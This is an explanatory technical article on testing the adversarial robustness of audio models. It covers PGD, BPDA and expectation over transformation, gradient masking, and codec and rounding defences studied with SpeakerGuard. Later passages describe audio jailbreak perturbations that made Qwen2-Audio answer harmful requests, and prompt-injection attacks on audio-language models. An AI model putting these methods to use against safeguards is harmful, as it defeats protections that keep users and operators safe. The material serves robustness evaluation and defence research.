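# Evaluating adversarially trained audio models against adaptive attacks

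## What a robustness claim for an audio model says, and how it is attacked

Audio models include speech recognisers, which transcribe words; speaker recognisers, which identify voices; and audio-language models, which are large language models that take sound as well as text and can answer questions about a recording or hold a spoken conversation. These models are neural networks, and they share a weakness that researchers have studied mostly in image classifiers. A small, deliberately computed change to the input can make the model give a wrong output, even when a person notices little or no difference. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

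Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed how far the weakness goes in speech recognition. They took 100 test clips, picked ten wrong transcripts for each, and for every pair found a quiet disturbance that made the recogniser DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence exactly. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card. (The altered clips stopped working once a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded them again.)

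The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Papers on this and related defences usually report how well the defended model performs under attack. That result depends on the attack as well as the model. An attack computed against the undefended model may fail because it wasn't designed to overcome the defence. A meaningful test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against the defended model.

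### From waveform to output

The model receives a recording as a list of samples, typically 16,000 per second. Each is a 16-bit integer, which software usually rescales to between −1 and 1. The attacker adds a small number to each sample.

Most current models first convert the samples into a grid of energy values over time and frequency. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper's front end cuts the waveform into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), starting a new window every 10 milliseconds, and computes the short-time spectrum, which is the energy at each frequency within each window. Eighty filters sum that energy in bands on the mel scale, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching how the ear resolves them. A logarithm then compresses the result.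 These log-mel features form a grid with 80 values in each column and 100 columns per second of audio. An encoder, made of two convolution layers and a stack of Transformer blocks, turns the grid into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder produces the transcript from them piece by piece.

Speaker recognisers start from similar spectral features. They usually reduce a recording to one vector and score its similarity to the vectors of enrolled speakers (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*). Audio-language models put a language model where Whisper has its decoder. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) computes 128 mel channels, runs them through an encoder initialised from Whisper's, and uses a small adapter network to map the output into the language model's vector space at 25 vectors per second. *LLM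 can Read Spectrogram* (2026) drops the encoder and projects the log-mel features almost directly into the language model.

An attacker with access to the model's weights wants the gradient of the model's error. For each sample in the audio, the gradient gives how fast the error would rise if that sample's value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes this gradient as long as every step between the audio and the error can pass a gradient back.

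| Step | Operation | Does it pass a gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-time spectrum | Windowing, Fourier transform, magnitude | Yes |
| Log-mel features | Weighted sums, then a logarithm | Yes |
| Encoder, adapter, language model | Matrix products and smooth functions | Yes |
| Speaker scores or word probabilities | Similarity or normalisation | Yes |
| Final choice of speaker or word | Picking the largest value | No, but the attacker can use the scores before it |
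| Conversion to discrete audio tokens | Rounding, or picking the nearest entry in a codebook | No |

The front end offers no protection by itself, because attackers can differentiate through it. Carlini and Wagner did so with DeepSpeech's spectral features in 2018, and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) does so with a fixed log-mel extractor.

Discrete tokens are the main obstacle to computing the attacker's gradient. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides audio-language models by how sound enters the language model. If it enters as continuous vectors, the gradient runs from the output all the way back to the waveform. If the model uses discrete tokens, or a mixture of tokens and continuous vectors, the gradient stops at the quantisation step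 and the attacker has to estimate it. The paper's attacks still succeeded on all 13 models tested. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni uses both routes. Its tokeniser rounds speech to one of 6,561 codes, but the gradient can still pass through the continuous route.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. For a perturbation that may change each sample by at most ε, it reads

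$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is a clip, y its correct label or transcript, θ the model's weights, and δ the perturbation, with one entry δᵢ per sample. The loss L measures how wrong the output is. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one sample. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that increases L the most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep L low even under that perturbation.

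If a trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and drive the loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model on those clips. Exact solutions are out of reach for networks of any size, so trainers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and keeps the change within the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

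Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for this budget clips every sample to within ε of its original value. The search usually begins at a random point inside the budget. An attacker who wants a particular output computes the loss against that output and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

*Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) used ε = 0.002 and α = ε/5 = 0.0004 on a speaker recogniser. This example uses made-up values for three samples partway through an attack with those settings.

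| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.1200 | −0.0450 | 0.3000 |
| Perturbation so far | +0.0018 | −0.0005 | −0.0020 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.7 | −0.02 | −3.1 |
| Perturbation after the step | +0.0022 | −0.0009 | −0.0024 |
| Perturbation after projection | +0.0020 | −0.0009 | −0.0020 |
| New value | 0.1220 | −0.0459 | 0.2980 |

Only the sign of the gradient matters, so the second sample moves as far as the others although its gradient is tiny. Projection then trims the first and third. With this step size, a sample needs ten steps in one direction to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. That paper's training attack also uses ten steps. The evaluators ran 100 steps for testing, which is appropriate because a model should face a stronger search in testing than in training.

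A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. It is weak on audio. Carlini and Wagner found that it could make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase incorrectly but could not make it output a chosen phrase, because the spectral front end and the recurrent network make the loss too nonlinear for one linear step to reach the target.

Evidence for trusting PGD as the inner attack comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any other attack that relies only on gradients. Their experiments used two small image datasets, and an isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist.

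### The budget in decibels

Papers also give the size of a perturbation in decibels, by two conventions with opposite signs. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

where P is the mean of the squared samples. For the three samples above, P is 0.0355 for the signal and 0.0000029 for the perturbation, which gives about 41 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks instead. The largest change is 0.002 and the largest sample 0.3, so their measure gives 20 log₁₀(0.002/0.3), or about −43.5 dB. A quieter perturbation has a higher SNR and a more negative peak figure.

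The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) over a whole clip depends on how loud the speech is. Suppose the attack pushes every sample to the edge of the budget, ±0.002. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06, the SNR is 29.5 dB, close to the roughly 30 dB cited in the speaker-recognition paper as the reason for choosing this ε. For a recording at a third of that level, it is 20 dB. The same ε can be faint hiss on one clip and plain noise on another, which is a good reason to report both ε and the SNR.

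Budgets can also differ widely between results. Carlini and Wagner's first attack needed a perturbation of −31 dB on average, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. On a clip that peaks at 0.3, that allows changes of about 0.0085, four times the budget in the worked example. A recogniser that was robust at 0.002 might still fail against their attack at its usual strength, and the two results would be consistent.

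### What a complete claim names

The claim "our model is robust to adversarial noise" is too vague to test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every defence, covering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An experiment can refute the claim if it also specifies the task, the attack that the evaluators ran, and the metric. With invented figures, a complete claim might be that a model identifying 250 speakers from short clips names the right speaker for 60% of test clips under attack. The attacker tries to make the model give any wrong name, has its weights, knows the defence, and changes each sample of the waveform by at most 0.002. The attack runs 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

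A robustness claim needs to specify the task more precisely than "speaker recognition", which can mean choosing among a fixed group of speakers, accepting or rejecting one claimed identity, or doing both at once. Each of these tasks can fail in different ways.

The attacker's goal matters because a targeted attack, which must produce one chosen output, is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any error. A defender of a classifier should therefore claim resistance to untargeted attacks. In transcription, however, turning "sentence" into "sentense" counts as an untargeted success but helps an attacker very little. Audio work therefore often tests targeted attacks, but a low success rate for these is weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate for untargeted attacks.

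Papers often conflate an attacker's access to the model with their knowledge of the defence. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the model or attack a stand-in. An attack computed on one model and then played to another is called a transferred attack. Separately, the attacker may or may not know about the defence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues combine these distinctions into four settings, from black-box non-adaptive, which is easy for a defence to survive, to white-box adaptive. Security researchers assume by default that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is known as Kerckhoffs's principle. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws.

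A robustness claim should state the budget and the attack with all their settings, including step size, number of steps, number of restarts, and loss function. It should not depend on limiting the attacker to a few steps because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. An attack meant to refute the claim must also stay within the stated budget. One that uses twice the stated ε may reveal something useful about the model, but it does not refute the original claim.

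Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still handles correctly under a stated attack and budget, and attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Transcripts call for word error rate (WER), which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the true transcript. If a model gets two words wrong in a ten-word sentence and adds one, the WER is 30%. Insertions can take WER past 100%. WER is also sensitive to trivial differences in text. Radford and colleagues standardised spelling and punctuation before scoring, and WER fell by up to half on some datasets without any change to the recogniser. Two papers that clean up text differently can therefore report different damage from the same attack. Every robustness figure also needs the matching figure for clean audio, since a model can gain robustness by getting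 worse at ordinary speech.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of clips on which the model stays correct under every allowed perturbation. Testing every perturbation is infeasible because, at ε = 0.002, each 16-bit sample can take about 131 values, and one second of audio has 16,000 samples. An attack searches only a tiny part of this space. A successful attack proves that a clip is vulnerable, but a failed one could mean either that the clip is safe or that the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

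Running several attacks tightens the bound if the evaluator combines their results clip by clip. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 clips, attack B also succeeds on 40, and 20 clips are on both lists. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. A real attacker would use whichever attack works on a given clip, and together the two succeed on 60 clips, so the figure to report is 40%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines several attacks in its test suite, AutoAttack, because attacks with similar overall scores often succeed on different inputs.

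*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how loose the bound can be. One defence it examines was a group of image classifiers trained to disagree with one another, with a reported accuracy of 48% under ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size brought this down to 26%. Fifty steps gave 20% and 250 steps gave 10%, after which further steps made no difference. Three random starts per image gave 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. That gave 5%, and repeating it a few times gave 0%. The weights were the same throughout, so the 10% plateau overstated robust accuracy by ten points even though PGD had plainly converged.

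A mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness, but such a proof usually needs a network designed for it and covers only small perturbation budgets. Nearly all robustness claims about large audio models are based instead on attacks that failed.

### Gradient masking

Some defences hide useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every audio sample to a coarse grid. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. A perturbation that shifts enough samples to a different grid value may still fool the model.

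Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of a step such as rounding or because of numerical instability. Attackers get around them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step on the forward pass and substitutes a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw is misleading for the next. Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) to average the gradient over many draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, for instance to clean an input, and the gradient becomes extremely small or large. The attacker then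 reformulates the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences that had claimed white-box robustness at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model set out in the defence's own paper. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero for one defence that randomly resized and padded images. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

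Adversarial training can still have the same problem if its inner attack is weak. One of the seven defences replaced each pixel value with a coarse code, and its designers trained it against an attack they had built for such codes. They reported 80% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut that to 30%. The model had learned to withstand a weak attack, and the coding had made it less robust than plain adversarial training, which reached 47%.

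Almost no defence paper tried an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. The original evaluations had reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence, stopped the search too soon, or maximised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded. In one case, the code took a logarithm of a logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unreliable, and the reported accuracy under attack fell from 57% to less than 5% when the defence was re-evaluated. Including an adaptive attack is therefore only a minimum requirement for a paper, and the reader still has to check how thorough the attack was.

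All nine of the 2018 defences and twelve of the thirteen from 2020 protected image classifiers, so the rates may not carry over to audio. The logic still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the input numbers represent.

### Warning signs

Masked gradients leave traces in a paper's own results, and a reader can often find them without running anything.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is the clearest sign that a model's gradients are misleading. Someone with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so the extra knowledge cannot make them a weaker attacker. The pixel-coding defence showed this sign. The white-box attack in the paper that proposed it left 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from another model left 67%.

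When a one-step attack beats a many-step one, the many-step search is probably getting stuck, because it can explore the whole budget and should do at least as well. This result would be especially odd on audio, where single-step attacks are weak.

An attack should succeed more often as its budget grows, and nearly always when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the recording with a different one. Once ε reaches the peak level of the loudest clip, the attacker can reduce every clip to silence, and no model can beat guessing on silence. If accuracy is still above chance at that point, the attack is broken. The one speech defence among the thirteen drew suspicion because the attack in its own paper had no limit on distortion and still sometimes failed.

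Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate does not rise, since a rise would mean that the evaluators had stopped too early. A flat result is harder to interpret because it can occur either when the attack has converged or when the gradient is zero. The shape of the whole curve helps to distinguish the two cases. Success that climbs and then levels off suggests convergence, while success that is low and flat from the first steps suggests that the attack never made progress. Plotting the loss for a few individual clips usually shows which case applies. If the loss hardly moves, the next thing to try is an attack that does not use gradients.

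An adaptive attack that does no better than one ignorant of the defence deserves the same suspicion, because knowing the defence should help.

None of these signs is conclusive, and a defence without them may still be weak. One of the thirteen defences used adversarially trained detectors to reject suspicious images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. It had no obvious gradient problem, and the paper that proposed it included an attack designed for the full system. But that attack used its budget to raise the scores of all the detectors, when it needed to fool only the one for the class that the classifier had predicted.

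## Audio codecs and rounding that block the gradient

Many proposed defences change the recording before it reaches the model. They round the samples, filter the sound, or compress and decompress it with a codec such as MP3, in the hope of removing a fragile perturbation. These defences take little compute because the model doesn't need retraining. Many of them also break the chain of derivatives that PGD needs, so an evaluator first has to find out which steps block the gradient and which only seem to.

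### Obstacles in software and in mathematics

Log-mel features can look non-differentiable when they aren't. A program may compute them with a separate tool and pass the finished grid to PyTorch, the software framework that runs the network and tracks its gradients. PyTorch can then work back as far as the grid, but it has no record of how the waveform produced it. The mathematics is smooth all the same. For one window of N samples xₙ, with window weights wₙ and mel filter weights h, the feature in band b is

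$$m_b = \log \sum_k h_{bk}\,|X_k|^2, \qquad X_k = \sum_n w_n x_n e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

and its derivative with respect to one sample is

$$\frac{\partial m_b}{\partial x_n} = \frac{2 w_n \sum_k h_{bk}\, \mathrm{Re}\left(\overline{X_k}\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\right)}{\sum_k h_{bk}\,|X_k|^2}$$

This derivative exists whenever the band contains any energy. The energy is in the denominator, so a small perturbation can move the feature a long way in a quiet band. (Programs usually put a floor under the energy before taking the logarithm. Cells below the floor pass no gradient, but this matters only near silence.)

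Rewriting these few operations in PyTorch gives the attacker the whole gradient. Earlier researchers had found it difficult to optimise through this kind of transform, and those working on hidden voice commands had built their audio one frame at a time. With the full gradient, Carlini and Wagner could adjust every sample of a clip together, for up to 5,000 steps. An evaluator who rewrites a front end should run both versions on the same clips to confirm that the features match. They should then change a few samples slightly and check that the loss changes by the amount the gradient predicts.

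Rounding blocks the gradient however it is implemented, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Lossy codecs have the same problem because they round numbers internally to save space. Many recognisers also drop frames to remove silence. The decision to keep or drop a frame has no useful derivative, but the gradient still passes through the kept frames, so the attacker can treat the list of kept frames as fixed during each step.

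Speech recognition has a similar obstacle at the output, where a search picks the most likely transcript. Carlini and Wagner avoided it by optimising a loss computed before the search. They then refined the attack for a simple decoder that takes the most likely character in each frame, which reduced the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB. But an attack optimised against a simplified version of a component can overfit to that version. With a decoder that compares many candidate transcripts, the refined examples often produced transcripts that were close to the target phrase but didn't match it.

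### BPDA on a rounding defence

If Q is the rounding function, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L(Q(x))}{\partial x} = L'(Q(x)) \cdot Q'(x)$$

and the zero in Q′ wipes out everything the network's gradient contains. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) still runs Q forwards but replaces Q′ with the derivative of a smooth function that behaves roughly like Q. For rounding, the usual choice is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The output of rounding is never more than half a grid step from its input, and over a wide range the staircase climbs at the same average rate as a straight line.

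Most of the evidence on codecs comes from a 2022 study of speaker recognition by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. They tested a defence that rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 512 on the 16-bit scale, which is a grid step of 1/64, or about 0.0156, on the scale from −1 to 1. The example below applies this rounding to three made-up samples, with a budget of 0.002 and PGD steps of 0.0004. It holds the network's gradient constant for simplicity.

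| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.1185 | −0.0450 | 0.3040 |
| After rounding | 0.1250 | −0.0469 | 0.2969 |
| Gradient at the rounded value | −1.5 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| True gradient at the original value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BPDA gradient at the original value | −1.5 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Value after four BPDA steps | 0.1169 | −0.0434 | 0.3056 |
| After rounding | 0.1094 | −0.0469 | 0.3125 |

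After the first BPDA step, all three samples still round to their old values. Sample 3 crosses a rounding boundary at the second step and sample 1 at the fourth. Each sample's rounded value then changes by a full grid step of 0.0156, although the attacker has moved the sample itself by at most 0.0016. To a linear approximation, the four steps raise the loss by about 0.055, compared with the 0.006 they would add on an undefended model.

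Rounding can therefore amplify an attack on the samples that cross a boundary. If sample values are spread evenly between grid points, about a quarter of them lie within 0.002 of a boundary. The attacker cannot affect the rest, including the quietest samples, which round to zero whatever the perturbation. A coarse grid can still reduce the attacker's options, but the zero gradient does not measure how many remain.

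### Twenty-two transformations of a speaker's voice

Chen, Zhao and colleagues built an evaluation platform, SpeakerGuard, and used it to test 22 input transformations. Four work on the waveform over time (rounding, added noise, and two kinds of smoothing), three change its frequency content, seven are codec settings, and eight are versions of a method that clusters similar feature frames and replaces each cluster with its average. The recogniser was ivector-PLDA, an older statistical system that summarises a recording as one vector and compares it with the vectors of enrolled speakers. It correctly identified which of ten speakers was talking in 99.8% of 1,000 clean clips. All the attacks were untargeted.

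The evaluation used four white-box attacks and three black-box attacks. The white-box attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method, PGD, a version of PGD with a different loss, and an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation without a fixed limit. Among the black-box attacks, FAKEBOB estimates gradients from queries, SirenAttack searches with a swarm of candidate perturbations, and Kenansville removes components of the signal until the answer changes. The attacks with a fixed budget used ε = 0.002. Ten PGD steps reduced the undefended recogniser's accuracy from 99.8% to 0%, even though it drops silent frames.

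In the first round, the attacks targeted the undefended recogniser, and the altered clips then went through the defensive transformation. The last column below gives the lowest accuracy across all gradient attacks at ε = 0.002, including PGD runs with other step sizes.

| Transformation | Setting | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
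| Rounding | Multiples of 512 | 86.8% | 61.2% | 48.7% |
| Opus, constant bit rate | 8 kbit/s | 88.6% | 17.4% | 13.7% |
| Speex, constant bit rate | 11 kbit/s | 93.8% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| AMR, constant bit rate | 6.6 kbit/s | 96.8% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| AAC, constant bit rate | 15 kbit/s | 92.7% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 24 kbit/s | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AAC, variable bit rate | Quality level 1 | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
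| MP3, variable bit rate | Quality level 4 | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

A constant-bit-rate codec uses the same number of bits for every second of sound, while a variable-bit-rate codec uses more where the sound is complex. Neither type did well here. The codecs looked far better against the smallest-perturbation attack at its weakest setting, with accuracies between 84% and 95%, but that attack stops just past the decision boundary, at an SNR of 53 dB, so almost any disturbance undoes it.

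Running more optimisation steps didn't always help an attacker who ignored the codec. In one series of PGD runs, where the step size shrank as the number of steps grew, accuracy with AMR compression rose from 5.5% at ten steps to 38.4% at 100. The longer search probably fitted the perturbation to details of the undefended recogniser that AMR then changed.

The second round used adaptive attacks. The black-box attacks now queried the defended system. The white-box attacks used BPDA, which replaced the gradient of rounding and of all seven codec settings with that of the identity, and expectation over transformation for the randomised defences. Both white-box and black-box attacks reduced accuracy with rounding. The variable-bit-rate codecs, which had already failed completely against PGD, now also failed against the smallest-perturbation attack. This attack cut accuracy by 70.1 percentage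 points with variable-rate AAC and by 59.8 points with variable-rate MP3, while SNR fell by no more than 4.1 dB.

BPDA did not work against the constant-bit-rate codecs. At ε = 0.002, the adaptive gradient attacks did no better than the attacks that ignored the codec. The smallest-perturbation attack could still succeed, but only with perturbations roughly ten times larger in amplitude for AAC and eight times larger for MP3. Its SNR dropped from 53.0 dB to 32.7 dB and 34.7 dB, respectively. Carlini and Wagner had found a similar increase in speech recognition, where BPDA examples needed about 15 dB more distortion to survive MP3 compression.

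Even with that extra noise, the perturbations that beat constant-rate AAC and MP3 had no more power on average than the ones the main experiments already allowed, since ordinary PGD at ε = 0.002 produced SNRs between 31 and 33 dB. They may have exceeded 0.002 at some individual samples, because the attack that produced them doesn't limit the peak.

The other transformations also became less effective once the attacker knew about them. Added noise had been the best defence in the first round, with 77.8% accuracy against ten-step PGD, but attackers could defeat it by averaging over many noise draws or aiming for a higher-confidence error. The same was true of feature clustering, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues later combined with adversarial training. Both randomised methods still worked against most of the black-box attacks, because the same query could return different scores, which made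 the attacks' estimates unreliable.

### A failed BPDA attack is not evidence of robustness

The codecs gave little protection at constant bit rate, although the result is easy to misread as a success. With Speex, an attack that ignored the codec reduced the recogniser to identifying the speaker correctly in only 17 clips in 1,000. An adaptive attacker can always run that attack and pass the result through the real codec, so the robust accuracy to report is at most 1.7%, however badly BPDA does. For Opus, the best of the five codecs, it is at most 13.7%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten speakers.

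Chen, Zhao and colleagues ranked the defences by a score that combines clean accuracy with average accuracy across all attack settings. For Speex, that average is about 37%, because it covers both strong and weak attacks.

FAKEBOB, an attack that needs no gradient, estimates a direction from 50 noisy copies of the clip, which is crude for a recording with tens of thousands of samples. Querying through the codec still lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 23.1% with constant-rate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% with MP3. Against the variable-rate codecs, querying this way made the attack less effective. Chen, Zhao and colleagues concluded that a variable bit rate makes compression more resistant to black-box attacks. But PGD reduced accuracy to 0% with both variable-rate codecs at the same budget, so the changing bit rate made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

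SpeakerGuard also includes a small test of other kinds of attack. A hidden voice attack distorts speech until people hear only noise but the recogniser still identifies the speaker. One version reverses the signal within short windows and tries different window lengths, so it needs no gradient. A speech synthesis attack imitates the speaker's voice, and its adaptive version also adds a perturbation that PGD computes through the codec. The figures are attack success rates, first for the attack that ignores the codec and then for the adaptive attack.

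| Constant-rate codec | Hidden voice, no gradient | Synthesis, PGD through the codec |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 38.0% → 69.4% | 78.3% → 72.2% |
| Speex | 64.0% → 93.2% | 80.2% → 70.6% |
| AMR | 49.5% → 92.7% | 88.6% → 88.2% |
| AAC | 31.6% → 69.1% | 86.9% → 90.2% |
| MP3 | 23.3% → 68.0% | 88.5% → 90.9% |

Knowledge of the codec improved the gradient-free attack in every case, by 29 to 45 points. It barely helped the gradient-based attack, and weakened it when the codec was Opus or Speex. Hidden voice attacks have no perturbation budget, so these results can't refute a claim about ε = 0.002, but they make it likely that the codecs were stopping the optimiser.

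### Why the identity fails for some codecs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the distance between each waveform before and after the transformation, which they found to be much smaller for rounding and the variable-bit-rate codecs than for the constant-bit-rate ones. A codec gives more bits to the parts of a sound that matter most to listeners. They think this misaligns the output with the input in time, which makes the identity function a poor substitute for the codec when computing gradients.

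A timing error would be enough to ruin BPDA. The identity assigns the gradient at each output sample to the input sample in the same position, but if the codec delays the sound by d samples, that gradient belongs d samples earlier. For a gradient component at frequency f, with r samples per second, the cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the correct one is cos(2πfd/r). Consider a delay of eight samples at 16,000 samples per second, which is half a millisecond. The similarity is still 0.95 at 100 Hz, but at 1,000 Hz it is −1, so the attacker pushes that component in exactly the wrong direction.

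But the measurements don't establish that timing was the cause. A delay, a change in volume, the loss of high frequencies and coding noise all increase the distance between two waveforms, and they have different remedies. An attacker can easily correct a fixed delay by measuring it and shifting the gradient by the same amount, but shifting doesn't remove coding noise. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest aligning the two waveforms or using a more accurate approximation, but leave both for future work.

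Unequal bit allocation also can't fully explain the result, since variable-rate AAC and MP3 allocate bits unequally too. The constant-rate codecs may simply have been set to compress more. The researchers chose each setting for its balance of clean accuracy and resistance to the one-step attack, which led to rates between 6.6 and 24 kbit/s, against 256 kbit/s for the uncompressed recording. The variable-rate settings hardly affected clean accuracy, while the constant-rate ones lowered it by 3 to 11 points. Testing AAC at several constant rates, up to the average rate of the variable version, would distinguish between the two explanations.

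Codec design may also matter. MP3 and AAC store a rounded spectrum. Speex, AMR and Opus at low bit rates describe speech as a source signal passing through a filter, then synthesise a new waveform from that description. These three were the codecs where PGD either did not help the synthesis attack or made it worse. The differences are small for AMR, so this is only a hint.

### Better stand-ins for a codec

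Replacing a whole codec with the identity discards structure that an attacker could use. Most of MP3 is differentiable, including the transform to frequencies, the scaling of each band and the transform back. An attacker can rewrite those parts in PyTorch, hold the encoder's bit allocation fixed during each attack step, and use the identity only for rounding. This limits the approximation error to the rounding, where the identity is a reasonable substitute.

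Speech codecs that search for the best-matching source signal are harder to rewrite in differentiable form. An attacker could instead train a network to imitate the codec, using pairs of original and compressed clips, then run the real codec in the forward pass and use the network's gradient in the backward pass. The network may reproduce the compressed sound well but still give poor gradients, because matching the codec's output doesn't ensure that it matches how that output changes after a tiny change to the input. An evaluator can check whether a step along the estimated gradient raises the loss through the real codec more often than a random step of the same size. If it doesn't, a failed attack is not evidence that the model is robust.

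A newer approach puts a neural codec inside the attack. Neural codecs are networks trained to compress sound, so gradients pass through everything except their rounding step. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodecAttack, which optimises its perturbation in such a codec and aims to make audio-language models produce a chosen output even after compression. Researchers had studied codec compression as a way to detect and remove perturbations, and Roh and colleagues say no existing attack had been shown to survive it. That can be true only of attacks on audio-language models, since Carlini and Wagner made MP3-resistant examples for a speech recogniser in 2018. The design is plausible because a perturbation built from sounds that one codec can represent is more likely to survive another.

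Experiments on frequency removal suggest how much an attacker can gain by optimising again. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations that make the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio answer requests it should refuse. The full perturbation succeeded on 76.7% of 520 requests. When they deleted half of its frequency bands, chosen as one random block, average success on 50 requests fell to 1.5%. When they instead optimised new perturbations confined to random sets of frequencies covering about half the spectrum, average success was 86% on 20 requests. Perturbations confined to one or two bands succeeded at most 40% of the time, so a severe enough restriction does weaken the attack. The blocks and the random sets had different shapes and the second sample was small, but the gap is very wide. A codec that discards part of the spectrum could look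 like an excellent defence when tested on old perturbations but still do poorly against new ones.

### Discrete speech tokens

Audio-language models that use discrete tokens have their own rounding step. The tokeniser computes a vector for each short stretch of sound but passes on only the index of the nearest codebook entry. A small change to the waveform usually doesn't change the index, and when it does, the language model receives a different token.

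The identity is harder to apply here than with rounded samples, because the language model looks up each token in its own table of vectors. These vectors may have no simple relation to those in the tokeniser's codebook, and may not even have the same length. One alternative is to blend the language model's vectors in the backward pass, giving the most weight to tokens whose codebook entries are closest to the tokeniser's vector. The blend varies smoothly with the sound, so it has a gradient. The forward pass still uses the single token that the real system would pick.

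The attacker can also split the search in two, first looking for token sequences that produce the desired output and then for a waveform that the tokeniser converts to one of those sequences. The second search can use the distance between the tokeniser's vector and the wanted codebook entry, which has a gradient. This search fails if no sound close to the original recording produces those tokens.

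AdvWave, a 2025 attack on audio-language models, uses a two-phase optimisation to deal with shattered gradients in the audio encoder. Chen, Kim and colleagues cite a reported success rate above 90% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In their own experiments, they used a simpler variant that adds a perturbation directly to the waveform. Qwen2-Audio receives sound as continuous vectors computed from log-mel features, so the gradient could be computed back to the waveform. They ran the attack for 3,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.01.

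A model with discrete tokens may well resist that direct attack better. To count the difference as robustness, an evaluator would have to run an attack built for the tokeniser, score it on the tokens the real system produces, and check every successful waveform against the same budget.

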